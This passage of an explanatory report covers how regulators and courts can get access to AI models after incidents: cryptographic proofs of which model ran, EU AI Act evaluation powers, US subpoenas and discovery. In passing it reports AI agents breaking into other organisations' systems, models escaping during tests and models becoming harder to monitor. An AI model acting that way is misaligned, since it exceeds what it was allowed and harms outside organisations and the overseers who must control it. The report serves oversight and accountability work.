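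In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster system called FlashProve, which Anthropic built with several universities and the company StarkWare. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's results on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

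| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights, once per model | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Produce proofs on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Check that proof | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Extra computing per GPU | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

At that speed, a proof for a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds. Proving every answer would be far too expensive for most products, but a regulator could ask for proofs of a random sample. If the developer had to prove one answer in 1,000, its computing would rise by about 7%. If it secretly used a different model for 1% of answers, 300 randomly chosen proofs would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the developer can't predict which answers the regulator will pick and can exactly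 reproduce honest answers when it makes the proofs.

FlashProve also requires some trust in its software. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand. FlashProve's proofs cover the model's replies, and nobody has yet shown that the same approach can prove the result of a probe or a gradient search on a model this large.

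For now, the most practical use is probably to prove which version is running. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop account from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as technically feasible and commercially useful. An auditor could confirm that customers are using the model that outsiders tested, and the developer could detect tampering by its own staff. This would help the regulator in the financial case only if the developer had published its commitment before the incident, because a later commitment could be to a model it had already repaired.

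## Can a regulator or a court compel access?

The European Commission can order the developer of a general-purpose AI model to give it access to nearly everything the developer's own staff can reach, including the weights. As of early December 2026, it had publicly used only its weaker power to ask for information. In the United States, a federal regulator has demanded documents and testimony, and people suing OpenAI have obtained chat logs and supervised access to training data. An injured person can't use the Commission's power and usually has to sue to get access. Neither a regulator nor a court can compel access to a version of a model that nobody kept.

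### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information from the developers of general-purpose AI models. These are roughly models that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products, like the language models behind chatbots. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers.

Article 92 goes further and lets the AI Office test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page, which has the text as amended in July 2026, lists two grounds: the information from Article 91 isn't enough to judge whether the developer is following the law, or there is a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement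 gets independent expert support* (2026).

Article 92 mentions only access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the details. It was adopted on 20 July and has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The table shows the kinds of access the regulation lists and what an investigator could do with each.

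| Access | Possible use |
|---|---|
| API | Question the model and check whether it has changed |
| Source code | Find errors in how the software prepares inputs or filters answers |
| Weights | Search for a backdoor with gradients, or compare the model with another |
| Hosting infrastructure | Find routing or chip faults like those behind Claude's bad answers in 2025 |
| Inspecting and modifying the system's state while using the model | Read activations and test what happens when they change |

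Access can also include every level that the developer's employees have, which is more than any evaluator invited by a developer is known to have had. Training data isn't on the list, so although employee-level access might include it, the Commission's right to it is less explicit than its right to the weights.

The Commission must specify the components it wants, the technical means of access and the deadline, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also set a minimum speed, which matters because a gradient search or thousands of test conversations would be impractical on a deliberately slow connection. The developer must remove any technical constraint that would materially impede the evaluation.

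The Commission can require the developer to stop logging the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions and train the model to answer them well. But the Commission then can't later use the developer's logs to confirm what the investigators did, so it would need careful records of its own to defend its findings in court.

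### Experts, secrecy and fines

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It can pick them through a public call or a procurement procedure, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the past 12 months. METR's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore count against it, although few other groups have comparable experience. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, says that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess leading models.

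The regulation lets developers object to an expert but not veto one. It also doesn't give them the right to edit an expert's findings, which OpenAI and Anthropic could do when they invited METR in.

Most of what the experts find will probably stay out of public view, because they must protect business secrets and follow security protocols. If the Commission starts proceedings that could lead to a fine, the accused developer can see the evidence after it receives the preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the complete file, sometimes only on the Commission's premises. The regulation gives no such right to someone harmed by the model.

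A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. The same limit applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the developer withdraw or recall it. In urgent cases, it can temporarily block a model before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach of the Act. For a large developer, losing the European market could be a stronger incentive to cooperate than a fine.

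### Has the Commission used this power?

There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 92. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, most of which weren't already in informal contact with the office.

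In October, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

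On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Opening an investigation wouldn't automatically give the Commission access to a model, and the implementing regulation allows it to demand access before opening one. If it finds the replies inadequate, it would have the first of the two grounds for an evaluation.

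Cornelißen also reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The testing doesn't show that the Commission had compelled either company to provide access. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Anthropic had earlier offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the case think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the companies' lawyers successfully argue that the exemption applies, the Commission might be unable to use its strongest investigative power on some of the most serious incidents so far.

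The AI Office may also not be ready for a full evaluation. The title of Pisonero Hernández's article puts the office's staff at 140, including 40 who work on safety. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, the EU's technology chief said extra capacity for testing models should be operational by 2027. In late November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January workshop on how to give outside evaluators employee-like access. The questions included what access is appropriate, how long it should last and when a developer may redact a report.

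### What Article 92 leaves out

The car's sign classifier isn't a general-purpose model, so the AI Office couldn't use Article 92 to examine it after a crash. The financial firm's assistant comes closer to qualifying, because the firm built it on another company's language model. But the grounds for an evaluation are the developer's compliance and systemic risk, and a few clients' losses on one fraudulent product might not justify one.

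The firm could alert the AI Office, which has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower channel and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model. None of these gives the complainant access to the model. Independent researchers have no right of access either, unless the Commission appoints them.

Even the Commission would depend on the developer to provide a working setup and the right version of the model. The threat of a fine discourages the developer from substituting a repaired version, but the swap would be hard to notice without version attestation from the time of the incident.

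### Separate rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act has different rules for high-risk systems, such as software that assesses whether people can repay a loan. Whether these rules apply depends on what a system is for, so they can cover a small, specialised model. The assistant that recommends investments probably wouldn't count as high-risk, and cars mostly fall under separate vehicle-approval rules.

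| Article | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically |
| 19 | The developer keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer does the same with its own logs, and reports serious incidents |
| 73 | The developer reports a serious incident, normally within 15 days, and investigates it |
| 74 | National authorities can examine documentation and data, and in some cases source code |

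Six months is much longer than the 30 days that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs by default. But Article 12 requires only records of relevant events, which may not be enough to rerun a decision.

Article 73 also protects evidence. As Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* sets out, the developer must tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. This could stop a developer from retraining the model without first telling the authorities, but it doesn't clearly require the developer to keep a copy of every version it has deployed.

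National authorities face stricter rules on access to source code than the Commission does. Under Article 74, an authority must make a reasoned request, need the code to check whether the system conforms to the Act, and have already exhausted tests based on the developer's data and documentation or found them insufficient. The article mentions source code but not weights. Since the Commission's regulation lists code and weights separately, a developer could argue that Article 74 doesn't cover weights.

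If the high-risk system contains a general-purpose model, the national authority may need information that only the model's developer has. Under the Act's original wording, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the authority can ask the AI Office to obtain that information, and the office must respond within 30 days with whatever it considers relevant. The authority would get information about the model, but not necessarily access to it.

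Most of this isn't in force yet. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk requirements, which were due to start applying in August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product

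The delay covers the sections that contain Articles 12, 19 and 26. Articles 73 and 74 are in another chapter, but they probably won't be much use to investigators until the delay ends, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also delayed.

### Subpoenas in the United States

In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios reported that the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

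Documents and testimony can show what a company knew, which tests it ran and what it told its customers. This may be all the FTC needs if its case is that the company made misleading promises about safety. An engineer's email warning about a fault could be better evidence for such a case than anything in the model's weights. But the FTC can't use this kind of evidence to rerun a conversation, remove a suspicious document from the model's context or check whether the developer's explanation of the fault is correct.

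The FTC Act lets the agency demand documents, physical objects, written answers and testimony, and ask a federal court to enforce the demand. It doesn't expressly provide for the kind of access that the EU's regulation does, such as changing a running model's state. The agency might argue that a file of weights is a document, but it would still need a way to run the model.

Recent state laws require reports rather than access. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks. The law exempts the incident reports from public records requests, so injured people can't get them that way. New York's RAISE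 Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents. Both laws concern severe dangers, so they would almost certainly not cover the financial firm's assistant.

### What plaintiffs have obtained in court

Someone who sues in an American federal court can use discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information that the other side controls. A judge could therefore order tests on a model as well as the delivery of files. But the request must be proportionate to the case, and the judge can restrict it to protect trade secrets.

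*Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case brought by book authors in California, shows how restrictive such an inspection can be. In September 2024, the two sides agreed on a protocol for examining OpenAI's training data. The authors' representatives could view the data in a secure room at OpenAI's office, on a computer with no internet connection. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave their phones and cameras outside. They could take notes on the data but couldn't copy it.

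The New York Times and other newspapers searched OpenAI's training data for their copyright case on two virtual machines the company provided. In November 2024, their lawyers told the court they had spent more than 150 hours on the search when OpenAI's engineers erased the results stored on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without its folder structure and file names, so the lawyers said they couldn't use it to show where OpenAI had used the newspapers' articles to build its models. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change they had requested. An investigator working on a developer's machines should save the results somewhere else, if the protocol allows it.

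The newspapers also wanted users' conversations with ChatGPT, to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended that September. In November, Wang ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations after removing details that could identify users. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

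A sample of that size is good for measuring how often something happens. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation in a million, the sample would contain about 20 examples. The sample would be a poor way to investigate one person's injury, because that person's conversation probably wouldn't be in it, and removing identifying details would make the conversation harder to recognise if it were.

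Neither the training-data protocol nor the order about the logs gave the plaintiffs OpenAI's weights. Copyright plaintiffs have less use for them, since they can show copying from the training data and the outputs. Someone injured by a suspected backdoor would have a stronger argument for testing the weights, perhaps in a similar secure room. They would also need expert witnesses who could do the testing, and the money to pay for it.

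European courts generally offer less discovery, but a new EU directive on product liability (2024/2853) could help injured people. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. It treats software as a product and lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the injured person has shown that their claim is plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, which could be as useful to the claimant as the evidence itself.

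### Developers abroad and missing versions

A developer outside the EU that offers a general-purpose model there normally has to appoint a representative in the EU, and under Article 92 the representative can be responsible for supplying what the Commission requests. The Commission then has a contact there, but the weights and the engineers may still be elsewhere. The Commission's main leverage is over sales in Europe, and it is weaker against a developer that does little business there or that has published the weights and can't control the copies.

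A person suing in Europe may be able to get evidence from an American developer. A US law, Section 1782 of Title 28, lets a federal court order a person or company in its district to provide evidence for a case in a foreign court. The judge can refuse the request, or limit it as in ordinary discovery.

Getting evidence from China is harder because its Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without the government's approval. An American court with jurisdiction over a Chinese developer can still order it to produce evidence and penalise it for refusing. The developer then has to choose which country's law to break, and if it has no assets in the United States, the penalty may have little effect.

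If the developer no longer has the version involved, no court can make the developer produce it. American courts can penalise a party that failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence once it should have expected a lawsuit. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable, require proof that the party meant to deprive the other side of it. A developer that routinely deleted an old model before anyone complained may face no penalty.

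An injured person should write to both the developer and the deployer as soon as possible, asking them to preserve the exact model version, its settings, the surrounding software and the logs. The letter doesn't force them to hand anything over, but it makes it much harder for them to claim later that they didn't expect a lawsuit.
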